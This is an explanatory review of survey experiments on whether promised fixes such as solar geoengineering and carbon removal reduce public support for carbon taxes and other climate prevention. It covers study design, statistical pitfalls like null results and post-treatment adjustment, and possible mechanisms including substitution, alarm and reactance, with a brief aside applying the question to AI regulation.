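# Experimental evidence on whether promised technological fixes reduce public support for precaution

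## What the experiments ask and how they work

Experiments on promised technological fixes test whether news of a future remedy makes people less willing to pay now to prevent the harm. In by far the most studied case, researchers test whether people become less willing to support a carbon tax after reading that particles in the stratosphere could cool the planet.

Researchers mostly avoided the idea of cooling the planet until 2006, when the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo with an essay. In *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, Wagner and Merk (2019) think the most important reason for the taboo may have been fear that such research would weaken efforts to cut emissions. If that fear is justified, it counts against doing and publicising the research, but if it isn't, scientists neglected a possible remedy partly for a bad reason.

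### The fixes and the prevention

A promised fix is a technology that nobody can yet use at scale but that its promoters say will remove or reduce a harm later. Costly prevention is action taken now that reduces the harm at its source.

Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation management or SRM, would cool the planet by reflecting slightly more sunlight back into space. One method would release reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and another would brighten low clouds over the ocean. According to *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a review by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, such methods could only mask the effects of warming. Carbon dioxide would stay in the air and continue to acidify the oceans. The legal scholar Albert Lin writes in *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?* (2013) that a programme that worked might also have to run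 for several hundred years, because temperatures would rebound abruptly if it stopped.

Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it in rock, land or the ocean. *Current levels of CDR* (Smith, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) puts current removal at about 2,200 million tonnes a year, nearly all of it from planting forests. Newer methods, such as machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air, contribute only about 2 million tonnes, according to figures in Net Zero Climate's *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*. The term "carbon removal" therefore covers both an old practice and a promised technology, and a reader's reaction may depend on which one a survey text describes. Carbon capture, by contrast, catches the gas at a smokestack before it reaches the air and stores it underground.

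For climate change, costly prevention means cutting emissions and adopting policies to achieve those cuts, such as a carbon tax. In an epidemic, it means social distancing, and the promised fix is a vaccine or drug. Where companies cause the harm, it means binding regulation, and the promised fix is that companies will regulate themselves. Self-regulation is not a technology, but it gives people the same reason to worry less.

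AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Automated alignment is the plan to have AI systems do much or all of the research needed to align more capable ones. As with carbon taxes, the question is whether promising a technological fix reduces public support for costly prevention, in this case strict AI regulation.

### "Moral hazard" and its rivals

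Most papers on the subject use "moral hazard" to describe the worry that promised technological fixes will reduce support for precaution. The term comes from nineteenth-century insurance, where its meaning was unsettled. Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues (2021), in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback*, quote a writer who complained in 1885 that it "involves rather a jumble of ideas than a definite perception". Some people in the trade used it for customers who burned down their own property for the money, and others for customers who were careless or of bad character. Economists later settled on a narrower meaning, in which insurance raises the risk by changing how the insured person behaves in ways that the insurer can't observe. This includes an owner who has no thought of arson but skips an expensive sprinkler system because the policy would cover a fire.

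Putting particles in the stratosphere doesn't fit the insurance model of moral hazard well. Insurance involves two parties, and the homeowner grows careless at the insurer's expense. Lin tries treating the government that sponsors geoengineering as the insurer and the voting public as the insured, but concedes that the two overlap. Wagner and Merk call the term "moral hazard" a misnomer. They compare the effect to a patient exercising a bit less after getting a prescription for statins, which shifts no loss onto anybody else. They also dislike the word "moral" because it makes an ordinary tradeoff look like a failing.

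Lockley and Coffman (2016), in *Distinguishing morale hazard from moral hazard in geoengineering*, want to separate moral hazard from "morale hazard", which in insurance usually means plain carelessness in people who know they have cover. They suggest that misuse of the term "moral hazard" may explain why experimenters have had trouble finding the effect they expected. Using the wrong term wouldn't stop an experiment from detecting a real drop in support for a carbon tax, but it can lead experimenters to expect a drop that isn't there. Much of the evidence that insurance changes behaviour gives less reason to expect an effect where nobody is passing a loss to someone else.

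Several other names are in use, and they don't all cover the same ground.

- *Risk compensation*, a term that Lin applied to geoengineering and that Reynolds, in *A Critical Examination of the Climate Engineering Moral Hazard and Risk Compensation*, also uses, means taking more risk because one feels safer. The standard example is the driver who speeds up after putting on a seat belt. It needs no second party.
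- *Mitigation deterrence* appears in the title of McLaren (2016), in *Mitigation deterrence and the "moral hazard" of solar radiation management*. "Mitigation" is the climate literature's word for cutting emissions. In the wide sense that Jebari and colleagues discuss, the term covers any route by which a fix delays the cuts, including lobbying and shifts in how politicians frame their options. SRM360's *Mitigation Displacement* swaps in "displacement", on the ground that "deterrence" suggests a threat.
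- *Crowding out* is the name Wagner and Merk prefer. In an experiment it means a measured fall in support for prevention, or in preventive behaviour, after news of a fix. A measured rise is *crowding in*, which some authors call "reverse moral hazard", as Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, note.

Crowding out is the easiest of these to work with, since it describes a result and leaves the cause open.

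The differences in scope affect what an experiment can show. In *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the 'moral hazard' argument*, Corner and Pidgeon (2014) distinguish three levels: a person might make less effort, a person might expect *other* people to make less effort, and governments might move money and attention away from existing climate policy. Researchers can use a public survey to measure the first and ask about the second. They can learn rather little about the third this way, because a random sample of adults does not include actors such as an oil company that uses geoengineering as an argument against a carbon tax.

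### A survey experiment, step by step

Lin doubted that anyone could test this effect directly, because a proper test would require knowing what climate policy a society would have adopted without its geoengineering programme, and nobody can observe that. Corner and Pidgeon accepted that certainty was out of reach but thought researchers could still study how people react to the prospect of geoengineering. A survey experiment does this on a small scale by comparing two groups of people who differ, on average, only in what they have just read.

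Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, ran an experiment that is a good example because it has nearly all the usual parts. They recruited 2,500 Americans through Prolific, an online panel, and kept the advertisement deliberately vague, describing a study of "current topics". Participants who guess a study's purpose may answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect, and a study with climate in the title may attract people with strong views about climate.

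A computer then randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. This spreads liberals, worriers and people who already know about geoengineering roughly equally across the groups, so any later difference between groups that is too large for chance must be caused by the texts.

Everyone read three short texts. Two of them, on abortion and on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, were the same for all. The third varied:

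- The *treatment* group read a paragraph about climate change and then one about solar geoengineering, with its possible benefits and its risks. This is balanced information: it gives both sides and does not present the fix as a replacement for prevention.
- The *salience control* group read the same paragraph about climate change, followed by one about ordinary ways of cutting emissions.
- The *content control* group read about racism, and nothing about the climate.

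The experiment includes a salience control because merely thinking about climate change might change people's answers. If the treatment group supports a carbon tax more than the people who read about racism, the cause might be geoengineering or the reminder that the planet is warming. Comparing the treatment group with the salience control helps to separate the two. But in this study the salience text described emissions cuts, which could itself have increased support for them. The geoengineering text would then appear to have lowered support even if it had no effect. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo acknowledge a problem of this kind and credit a reviewer with spotting it. A cleaner salience control describes climate change without discussing ways to address it.

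Participants answered a quiz question after each text and received a small payment for a correct answer. The researchers dropped anyone who failed a question twice or missed an attention check, which left 2,284 people. Because the groups read different texts, these exclusions could have unbalanced them. For example, a particular kind of reader might have failed more often on a harder text. The researchers therefore also ran the analysis with everyone included.

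Participants then rated their support for a carbon tax from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 5 ("strongly support"), among questions on unrelated policies that helped disguise the purpose. They also said how likely they were to cut their own emissions, and could give real money to a climate charity and click on a climate petition. To encourage honest ratings, the researchers used a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which participants also predict how others will answer and earn a bonus if their own answers are more common than the group predicted.

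Researchers convert results into standard deviations to compare studies that use different scales. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely answers spread around their average. If the SD of carbon-tax support is 1.3 points and the treatment group averages 0.26 points lower than the control group, the effect is −0.26 / 1.3 = −0.2 SD. By convention that is a small effect, about the same as if one reader in four moved down one step on the five-point scale and the rest gave the same answer as before.

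Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before looking at any data. Otherwise, a researcher with five outcomes and several possible comparisons could try them all and report whichever one looks interesting. They also specified in advance what would count as strong or weak evidence for moral hazard. Because testing five outcomes raises the chance of a false positive, they set the significance threshold at 1 percent instead of the usual 5 percent.

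### What a null result can prove

A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large. The usual cut-off is 5 percent, meaning that if the text had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up in fewer than one experiment in twenty. A result that misses the cut-off does not show that the text had no effect.

This example uses four invented experiments on the carbon-tax question, each with a treatment group and a control group of equal size and an SD of 1.3 points. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the difference between the groups, is 1.3 × √(2/n), where n is the number of people per group. The 95 percent range extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured difference and covers roughly the true effects that fit the data. The example also assumes that nobody would care about a change smaller than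 0.13 points (0.1 SD).

| People per group | Change in average support | 95 percent range | Significant? | Shown to be smaller than 0.13 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.20 | −0.56 to +0.16 | No | No |
| 2,500 | −0.20 | −0.27 to −0.13 | Yes | No |
| 2,500 | −0.02 | −0.09 to +0.05 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | −0.06 | −0.10 to −0.02 | Yes | Yes |

The first experiment found a drop of 0.20 points that could not be distinguished from chance. Its data were consistent with anything from a fall of half a point, which would be politically serious, to a small rise, so "no significant effect" here means only that the study was too small to tell. The second experiment found the same drop with 25 times as many people, enough to distinguish it clearly from chance.

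The last column shows the results of an equivalence test. The researcher first sets a bound, the smallest effect worth caring about, and then runs two tests. One checks whether the data rule out a fall as large as the bound, and the other checks whether they rule out a rise that large. If both succeed, the study has positive evidence that any effect is negligible, meaning smaller than the bound. The third experiment passes, but the first would fail even if its two groups had scored exactly the same, because 100 people per group are too few to estimate the effect to within 0.13 points. The fourth experiment found a real effect (it is statistically significant) that is too small to matter (it is also negligible).

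The conclusion then depends on the bound, and choosing one is a matter of judgment. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo tested several, the widest being 0.075 in the units of their regression, which are different from the SD effects described above. On the carbon-tax question, that bound works out at about 0.21 points on the five-point scale, or roughly 0.15 SD. Most people would call a shift of that size small, but it might be enough to change the outcome of a vote in a country split nearly evenly over a carbon tax.

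## Why news of a fix could lower, raise or not change support for prevention

News of a fix can change several of a reader's beliefs at once. Jebari and colleagues give the example of a city that builds a sea wall. Residents may feel safer and worry less about their emissions, but the wall may also remind them that the sea is rising. The net effect depends on which reaction is larger, which can't be worked out from theory alone.

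### An illustrative model

The model below is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Suppose that a person judges the benefit of prevention like this:

benefit = p × D × (1 − f)

Here p is the probability she assigns to the harm, D is the size of the harm, and f is the share of it she expects the fix to remove. The model assumes that prevention would remove all the harm the fix leaves behind. Suppose D is 100, meaning she would pay $100 a month to avoid the harm if it were certain, and a carbon tax would cost her $40 a month. She supports the tax if the benefit exceeds the cost.

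| What she believes | p | f | Benefit | Supports the $40 tax? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 0.5 | 0.1 | $45 | Yes |
| The fix will do more than she thought | 0.5 | 0.3 | $35 | No |
| The fix will do more, and the harm is likelier | 0.65 | 0.3 | $45.50 | Yes |

With f at 0.3, she supports the tax again once p passes 40/70, or about 0.57, and the benefit returns to $45 when p reaches about 0.64. If the news raises f only to 0.15, a p of about 0.53 is enough to restore the $45. An optimistic description of the fix and a cautious one could therefore have opposite effects on support, even if they worried readers equally.

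If researchers ask only about the tax, they can't distinguish someone who ignored the news from someone whose two reactions cancelled out. They also have to ask what people believe about the harm and the fix.

### Substitution and reassurance

The simplest reason to expect crowding out is substitution, where people want less of one thing when another that serves the same purpose becomes available. In the model, the news raises f and changes nothing else. People who read the news should then rate the fix as more effective than people who don't, and support for prevention should fall most among those who rate the fix highest.

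Merk and colleagues (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, tested for this pattern. Some of their German participants read about cooling the planet with stratospheric particles, and then all of them received €10 to keep or spend on carbon offsets. Readers who thought the particles would work bought about as many offsets as people who hadn't read about them. This is weak evidence against substitution. Only 211 people read the text, and only some of them thought the method would work, so the study could have missed a moderate fall in offset purchases.

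Substitution can also raise support for prevention, if news of a fix lowers people's expectations of it. Many people presumably already assume that somebody will invent a solution, and a sober description of a real technology may disappoint them. Bodansky and Parker (2021), in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, give an example involving experts. In 1988 scientists proposed fertilising the ocean with iron, so that algae would absorb carbon dioxide and carry some of it to the deep ocean when they died. More than a dozen field experiments then cast doubt on the method, and policymakers turned to other kinds of carbon removal. In the model's terms, learning about the fix lowered f, which should strengthen the case for prevention.

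News of a fix could also crowd out support for prevention by lowering p or D without changing f. A reader may conclude that a problem with a remedy can't be so serious, which should make her worry less about it. Solar geoengineering doesn't seem to reassure many people like this: only 3 percent of Merk and colleagues' readers said the text had made them less alarmed about climate change. Carbon removal may reassure people more. In *A new hope or phantom menace*, Baum and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to read about different climate technologies. Those who read about removing carbon through ecosystems were significantly more hopeful about climate change, and those who read about solar geoengineering were the least hopeful. But hope isn't the same as complacency, and the study found that both hope and worry went with greater support for the technologies.

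### Compensatory control

Compensatory control theory predicts that news of a fix will make people passive even if they don't consider how well it would work. According to the theory, people need to see the world as orderly. They can meet that need by feeling in control of their own lives, or by believing that something outside them is in control, such as an intervening God. When one source weakens, they rely more on the other. *Start making sense* (Rutjens, 2012) treats scientific progress as another outside source. A person who reads that science is advancing quickly feels that someone is in control, and so has less need to restore order by acting herself.

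This account predicts that good news about cancer drugs will make people less inclined to buy organic food, even though no cancer drug will help the climate. Readers of the good news should also agree less with statements such as "our lives are being ruled by randomness". If people first recall a time when they had full control, the news should make no difference, because they have already met their need for order. Rutjens reports that the news lowered the sense of disorder and that its effect disappeared after people recalled being in control, both in small samples of students in the Netherlands.

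The theory applies more clearly to personal action than to policy, because a person who installs a heat pump is exercising personal control. Supporting a carbon tax partly means asking a government to take control, so a person who feels the world is disorderly might want the tax more or might prefer to act alone. Most geoengineering surveys are about policy, and few measure feelings of disorder, so they provide little evidence for or against this mechanism.

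### Alarm

When a climate experiment shows crowding in, researchers usually attribute it to alarm. In one version, the alarm is about the climate: a reader may think things must be bad if scientists are considering such a drastic step, which raises p or D. Wagner and Merk compare this to a patient who is shocked into dieting by a first prescription for statins.

The other version is fear of the fix. A reader who dislikes the idea of particles in the stratosphere may want emissions cut so that nobody ever puts them there. The model has no place for this, so it needs another term:

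benefit = p × D × (1 − f) + q × H

H is the harm she expects from the fix, and q is the amount by which prevention lowers the chance that anyone uses it. If she puts H at $50 and q at 0.2, the new term adds $10. The benefit rises from $35 back to $45, even though she considers climate change no more serious than before.

News of a fix could raise support for prevention by alarming people about the climate, in which case they should also become more worried about climate change. It could also raise support by making people afraid of the fix itself. Their worry about climate change then need not change, but support should increase most among those who most dislike the technology.

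Merk and colleagues tried to separate these explanations after their adjusted analysis showed that readers of the geoengineering text bought more offsets. Asked directly, 42 percent of readers said the text had made them more alarmed about climate change. But readers expected only slightly worse climate impacts than non-readers did, and the difference was not significant at the 5 percent level. This comparison between groups deserves more weight than readers' own reports, because people are not very good at reporting how a text has changed them. Readers whose alarm had not changed bought about 0.8 more offsets than non-readers, and those who had become more alarmed bought about 0.7 more. Merk and colleagues concluded that people were reacting mainly to the threat of the technology itself.

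The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Readers who objected even to laboratory research on the particles bought more offsets than non-readers, but the difference was not significant at 5 percent. Readers with no objection to the research also bought more, and that difference was significant. Merk and colleagues suggest that someone can accept research and still want to prevent deployment. That explanation is reasonable, but it would fit almost any result. Also, only readers answered the question about research, so the analysis compares a self-selected part of one group with the whole of the others. People who object to geoengineering might have bought more offsets anyway. Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, later described the link to fear only as a hypothesis.

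Fear of a fix can nevertheless be a sound reason for prevention, at least for governments. Particles are cheap enough for one country to deploy alone, and the country that wants the most cooling, which economists call the "free driver", would set the temperature for everyone. McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues (2024), in *International Climate Agreements under the Threat of Solar Geoengineering*, model what the other countries would do. In their model, each country wants an amount of geoengineering equal to a fixed fraction of the gap between ideal and actual emissions cuts, and the fraction differs between countries.

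As an invented example, suppose the gap is 50 units. The free driver, a country with a fraction of 0.8, deploys 40 units. Its neighbour, with a fraction of 0.2, wanted only 10, so it gets 30 too many. If the neighbour cuts its emissions enough to narrow the gap to 40, the free driver deploys 32 units and the neighbour wants 8, so the excess falls to 24. This gives the neighbour a reason to cut emissions that it would not have without geoengineering, which McEvoy and colleagues call an "anti-driver incentive". Total emissions cuts can rise if excess cooling does a lot of damage, and can fall if it does little.

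Other models give results in both directions. Moreno-Cruz (2015), in *Mitigation and the Geoengineering Threat*, found that the prospect of geoengineering makes similar countries rely more on each other to cut emissions, but can push dissimilar countries into cutting more than is efficient. Fabre and Wagner, in *Availability of risky geoengineering can make an ambitious climate mitigation agreement more likely*, consider negotiations in which any country that prefers small cuts can limit the others to small cuts too. Such a country might accept large cuts if it expected that someone would otherwise use risky geoengineering. These predictions are about governments. An ordinary voter has almost no influence on whether another country uses geoengineering, though she might still support a carbon tax to make it less likely.

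### Reactance

Reactance, which comes from resentment of the message, can also raise support for prevention. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel that someone is restricting their freedom become motivated to win it back. As *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* describes, they may argue against the restriction, disparage its source or become aggressive. If an oil company advertised that carbon removal had made a carbon tax pointless, some viewers might feel that the company was trying to make up their minds for them and support the tax out of defiance, even if they were no more worried about the climate or carbon removal than before.

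Brehm thought researchers could not measure reactance directly and would have to infer it from its effects, according to *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames*. Psychologists have since written questionnaires for it. In *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, the researchers asked whether the message had "tried to manipulate me" or "tried to pressure me", whether it had made people angry, and whether their thoughts while watching had been mostly unfavourable. The questions about manipulation and pressure are the most useful for separating reactance from alarm, because a frightening account of a technology could also make someone angry or prompt unfavourable thoughts.

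*Don't touch that dial*, an experiment on smart thermostats, used such questions. People who got no clear justification for a change to the settings reported more anger and more negative thoughts than people who got one. No solar geoengineering experiment seems to have included such questions. Merk and colleagues report measures of worry, perceived effectiveness and acceptance of research, but not of felt pressure. Merk and Wagner ran their experiments through Facebook advertisements and recorded only likes and newsletter sign-ups.

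Reactance is also an unlikely explanation for most of the climate results, because balanced information doesn't pressure readers to give anything up. A better test would compare a neutral description of the fix with one that includes an instruction to stop supporting a carbon tax. If reactance matters, readers of the second version should feel more pressured and support the tax more, even if they are no more afraid of climate change or the fix.

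### Why the average may not move

Some people will not believe the news or will soon forget it, so their beliefs about the fix will not change. Others may never have weighed costs and benefits. Someone who regards cutting emissions as a duty, for example, has little reason to reconsider because a technology might help. In Merk and colleagues' experiment, people who felt a stronger moral obligation to help limit climate change bought more offsets. A difference of one standard deviation in that feeling was associated with about 0.8 more offsets.

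Average support will also stay the same if the news raises support among half the readers and lowers it by the same amount among the other half. In that case, the answers may be more spread out, and the two halves may differ in something the researchers measured beforehand, such as their politics.

A ceiling effect in measurement can hide a rise in support, because a person who already answers 5 on a five-point scale cannot report more. If half the sample is at 5 and a text would otherwise raise everyone's support by 0.2 points, the average rises by only 0.1. The ceiling does not limit falls, so it can even make a text appear to crowd out support. Suppose a text would raise support by 0.2 points in half the sample and lower it by 0.2 in the other half. If half of the people whose support would rise are already at 5, the measured average falls by 0.05. Researchers can check for this by looking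 at how many people in the control group gave the top answer, and at whether support rose among people who started lower down.

### When lower support is reasonable

The woman in the model who turned against the $40 tax may have been right. If the fix will remove 30 percent of the harm, the tax costs her $40 and brings a benefit of $35. If it will remove only 10 percent, the benefit is $45, and she is wrong to oppose the tax. She gives the same survey answer in both cases, so a measured fall in support does not by itself show that anybody made a mistake. The book *Geoengineering* similarly argues that a driver who speeds up after buckling a seat belt may be acting rationally, since driving faster has its advantages.

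Economists have estimated how much less prevention an effective fix would justify. Belaia (2019), in *Optimal Climate Strategy with Mitigation, Carbon Removal, and Solar Geoengineering*, added geoengineering to DICE, a widely used model that finds the path of emissions cuts that best balances their cost against climate damage. She assumed side effects so large that offsetting the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide would do as much economic damage as the warming itself, 2.2 percent of world output. Even so, the best policy used some geoengineering immediately, and the optimal carbon tax for 2030 was 30 percent lower than without it. Emissions still fell to zero, but later than without geoengineering, and warming levelled off at 3°C instead of 4°C.

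Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *The Geoengineering Put*, find a much smaller reduction. In their main scenario, the prospect of geoengineering lowers the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide, by about 3.4 percent. Part of the difference is that they assume later deployment, and they find much larger reductions if it comes early. They also include a 0.5 percent annual risk that geoengineering stops and temperatures jump. The more carbon dioxide has built up by then, the worse the jump would be. At high enough concentrations, an extra tonne does more harm with geoengineering than without it, so the optimal carbon tax is higher.

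A good fix could in principle justify more prevention. Reynolds points to income effects. If geoengineering spared people some of the cost of climate change, they would be richer and might spend part of the gain on cutting emissions. The income effect would have to be strong to justify more prevention, and both Belaia's model and Hartzmark and Shue's main scenario point to somewhat lower carbon taxes for now, though neither gives a reason to abandon them.

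Lower support is a mistake when people overrate the fix. The f in the model should account for the chance that the technology never arrives. A method that would remove 60 percent of the harm but has an even chance of working has an f of 0.3, and someone who hears "60 percent" and ignores the chance of failure will support too little prevention. Merk and colleagues cite Lin's argument that optimism and overconfidence would lead people to see geoengineering as a workable fix and give them an illusion of control.

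In *Navigating the 'moral hazard' argument in synthetic biology's application*, Lean (2024) proposes two conditions for a harmful moral hazard: people must change their behaviour because of the technology, and the result must be worse than if the technology did not exist. A very effective fix can meet the first condition but not the second. He thinks carbon capture at coal plants has done real damage. Its promise was a tacit justification for keeping Australia's inefficient Hazelwood power station open, although the technology could capture only 0.05 percent of the plant's emissions.

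Higher support can be a mistake too. Reading about stratospheric particles doesn't change how fast the planet warms, so a reader who raises her estimate of the danger from 0.5 to 0.65 needs some reason to think that scientists' interest in the particles is new evidence about the climate. It may be if she had underestimated how worried they were, but the strangeness of the idea is not evidence.

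## Survey experiments that describe solar geoengineering

Researchers in Britain and the United States have given people fairly neutral descriptions of solar geoengineering and then asked them about climate policy. They mostly found no clear change in support for costly prevention, and the changes they did find were small increases. Raimi and colleagues (2019) found a decrease, but they used a description that made the technology sound close to a complete solution.

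### Early experiments

Fairbrother (2016), in *Geoengineering, moral hazard, and trust in climate science*, gave some members of a nationally representative British sample a brief introduction to solar geoengineering, then asked about their willingness to pay taxes on polluting energy and their trust in climate science. For most people, the introduction changed neither.

The exception was conservatives who answered the tax question first. Among them, those who had heard about geoengineering trusted climate science more. Fairbrother connects this to a theory that conservatives distrust climate science largely because they dislike the regulation it seems to call for. A question about energy taxes reminds conservatives of a remedy they dislike, but those who have just heard about geoengineering also know of one that needs no tax. Fairbrother says his results support the theory only in part,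 and a result that holds for one political group under one question order could easily be due to chance. The result also concerns trust in climate science, which can increase without making people more willing to pay a tax.

The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how values shape people's views of risk, had earlier reported a similar result. Its *Key Insight* describes an experiment in which American and British participants assessed a scientific study on climate change. The researchers found no support for moral hazard and concluded that information about geoengineering might reduce polarisation between people with different values. Skeptical Science's *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?* argues that the text participants read did not present geoengineering as a supplement to emissions cuts and amounted to "misinformation dressed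 up as fact". If so, the experiment shows little about the effect of balanced information. Its main outcome was also how people judged climate science, not whether they would pay for prevention.

Austin and Converse (2021), in *In search of weakened resolve*, looked for crowding out in eight experiments with 2,514 people in total, using realistic information about solar geoengineering and carbon removal. They found no compelling evidence of a strong or reliable effect. The experiments averaged about 314 people each. If half of those people read about a technology, the 95 percent range would extend about 0.22 SD on either side of the result, so a single experiment could easily miss an effect of 0.1 or even 0.2 SD. If the eight experiments were similar enough to pool, the range would shrink to about 0.08 SD on either side.

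### A vote on a carbon tax

People tend to like climate policy in general more than they like any particular policy with a stated cost. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, therefore asked Americans how they would vote on a carbon tax modelled on a 2018 Washington state ballot measure. The tax would start at $15 per ton of carbon dioxide and cost the average person $10 a month. The government would spend the revenue on clean energy, clean air and water, and local communities.

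The survey ran online in June 2020. After dropping 168 people who failed to add 3 and 2, the researchers had 1,571 respondents. About half read an illustrated summary of solar geoengineering before the vote, and the rest read nothing. Everyone had already answered three questions about climate change, so the control group had the subject in mind too. Still, Cherry and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the summary's content from the effect of reading extra text.

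Of those who read the summary, 68.7 percent supported the tax, compared with 65.5 percent of those who didn't. If the summary had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in six (p = 0.172). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 1.4 points to a rise of about 7.8, which makes a large fall unlikely but doesn't establish a rise. The paper's headline finding, that information about geoengineering significantly increases support, comes from a second analysis, which adjusts for differences between respondents and gives a gap of 3.5 points (p = 0.040).

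Cherry and colleagues also sorted people by worldview, using two scales. One runs from egalitarian to hierarchical (everyone has a proper place and role), and the other from communitarian to individualistic. People above the average on the first scale counted as hierarchical, and people above the average on the second counted as individualistic. Every respondent appears twice in this table, once for each scale.

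| Worldview | Support without the summary | Support with it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 79.8% | 86.1% | +6.3 |
| Hierarchical | 45.6% | 45.7% | +0.1 |
| Communitarian | 79.4% | 85.6% | +6.2 |
| Individualistic | 47.0% | 46.7% | −0.3 |

All of the apparent crowding in came from egalitarians and communitarians, who already favoured the tax by about four to one. The researchers had some reason to expect this, because earlier work suggests that people with these worldviews readily accept accounts of risk that imply more regulation, while hierarchical and individualistic people tend to play such risks down. An egalitarian who reads about particles in the stratosphere may therefore be more easily alarmed. But Cherry and colleagues can't tell from the survey whether these respondents feared the technology, became more worried about the climate, or simply disliked technological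 solutions, and they leave the question to future research.

The contrast between worldviews is also uncertain. The researchers analysed each group separately, but finding a significant effect in one group and not in the other does not show that the groups differ. Egalitarians moved 6.2 points more than hierarchical people. A rough calculation from the published percentages, assuming an even split between readers and non-readers, gives that difference a standard error of about 4.6 points, so it could well be due to chance. The contrast looks stronger in the adjusted figures, but that result depends on the adjustment.

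### Adjusting for answers given after the text

Researchers often adjust for characteristics that predict the outcome, such as age or prior worry about the climate, which makes the estimate more precise. This is harmless if they measured the characteristics before anyone read the text, since the text can't have changed them. Cherry and colleagues also adjusted for answers people gave after reading it, including how well they thought the tax would reduce emissions, how much they thought it would hurt their local economy, and their worldviews.

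But the text may have changed those answers. In this invented example, 100 people read about geoengineering and 100 don't. Whatever they read, half of each group will vote for the tax and half against it, so the text has no effect on the vote. But reading it convinces 25 of the tax's supporters that the tax won't do much for the climate, though they still vote for it.

| | Think the tax effective | Think the tax ineffective |
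|---|---|---|
| Did not read | 50 people, all vote yes | 50 people, none vote yes |
| Read | 25 people, all vote yes | 75 people, 25 vote yes |

Support for the tax is 50 percent among both readers and non-readers. But an analyst who adjusts for perceived effectiveness compares readers with non-readers who gave the same answer about whether the tax is effective. Among people who think it effective, readers and non-readers vote the same way. Among those who think it ineffective, a third of readers vote yes and no non-readers do. Averaged over the whole sample, the text appears to raise support by about 21 points. Random assignment made the two groups alike, but the adjustment undid this by matching supporters whom the text had persuaded that the tax was ineffective with people who had opposed it all along. If the text had instead persuaded opponents that the tax was effective, without winning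 their votes, the same adjustment would have made the text appear to reduce support.

Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *Balanced messaging about solar geoengineering does not reduce average support for emissions reductions*. They apply it to both this study and the German offset experiment by Merk and colleagues. The criticism matters because researchers cite these two studies most often for crowding in.

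It is hard to say how much this matters for the carbon-tax vote. The adjustment moved the gap only from 3.2 to 3.5 points. Its main effect was to cut the standard error from about 2.3 points to about 1.7, as a harmless adjustment would. So there is no sign of a bias nearly as large as the one in the example. But the result is so close to the significance threshold that an upward bias of half a point would account for its significance. An analysis that used only the answers people gave before the summary would settle the question.

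The worldview results have a similar problem, because people answered the worldview questions after reading about geoengineering. If the summary had made some people more egalitarian, the egalitarian readers and non-readers would no longer be comparable. The published percentages are somewhat reassuring, because they imply that about 42 percent of non-readers and 43 percent of readers counted as hierarchical, and about 43 percent of both groups as individualistic. The summary could still have moved equal numbers of people in each direction, but that seems unlikely for questions about how society should be organised.

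### Four groups and eight policies

Antoan and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid this problem. In April 2024 they recruited 2,509 Americans through an online panel, with quotas for gender and party. Respondents first gave their political ideology, then read a short explanation of global warming. It compared carbon dioxide to a blanket and said that past emissions would go on warming the planet for hundreds or thousands of years. Respondents then said how concerned they were about global warming, how much of it they blamed on human activity, and whether they thought they could do anything about it. The researchers used only these earlier answers to adjust their results and define subgroups.

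A computer then assigned each person to one of four groups:

- The *control* group read nothing more.
- The *decarbonization* group read that cutting emissions is essential, with a list of key steps and a picture of solar panels and wind turbines.
- The *geoengineering* group read that cutting emissions won't immediately repair the atmosphere and that scientists are therefore studying other ways to cool the planet. The text described stratospheric particles, with their risks and benefits, and did not present them as either a replacement for emissions cuts or an addition to them.
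- The *both* group read the decarbonization text and then the geoengineering text.

Everyone, including the control group, had read the explanation of global warming, so comparisons with the control group accounted for the effect of being reminded of the problem. The researchers used the other groups to test whether describing geoengineering weakens the effect of a message about cutting emissions, as critics of geoengineering research fear.

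The researchers showed respondents four methods and asked which some experts consider promising. Two were made up, including pumping dry ice into the earth's crust. About 70 percent of people who had read a text about geoengineering picked the release of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, compared with about 20 percent of the others. Readers had therefore taken in the text, so a null result on policy can't be attributed to people skipping it.

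At the end of the survey, respondents rated eight policies from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the ratings into an index. The policies were an international emissions treaty, stricter fuel-efficiency standards, subsidies for renewable energy, a carbon tax, more nuclear power, energy-conservation rules, cuts in industrial emissions, and subsidies for clean-energy research.

None of the texts changed average support significantly, and all the estimates were slightly positive. People who read both texts scored 0.053 SD higher than the control group (p = 0.099), which implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about -0.01 to 0.12 SD. If the estimate for the geoengineering text alone was about as precise, the data rule out a fall of more than about 0.06 SD, since that estimate was also positive. This is fairly strong evidence that a balanced description doesn't reduce support, but weaker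 evidence that it doesn't increase support, since a rise of 0.1 SD remains possible.

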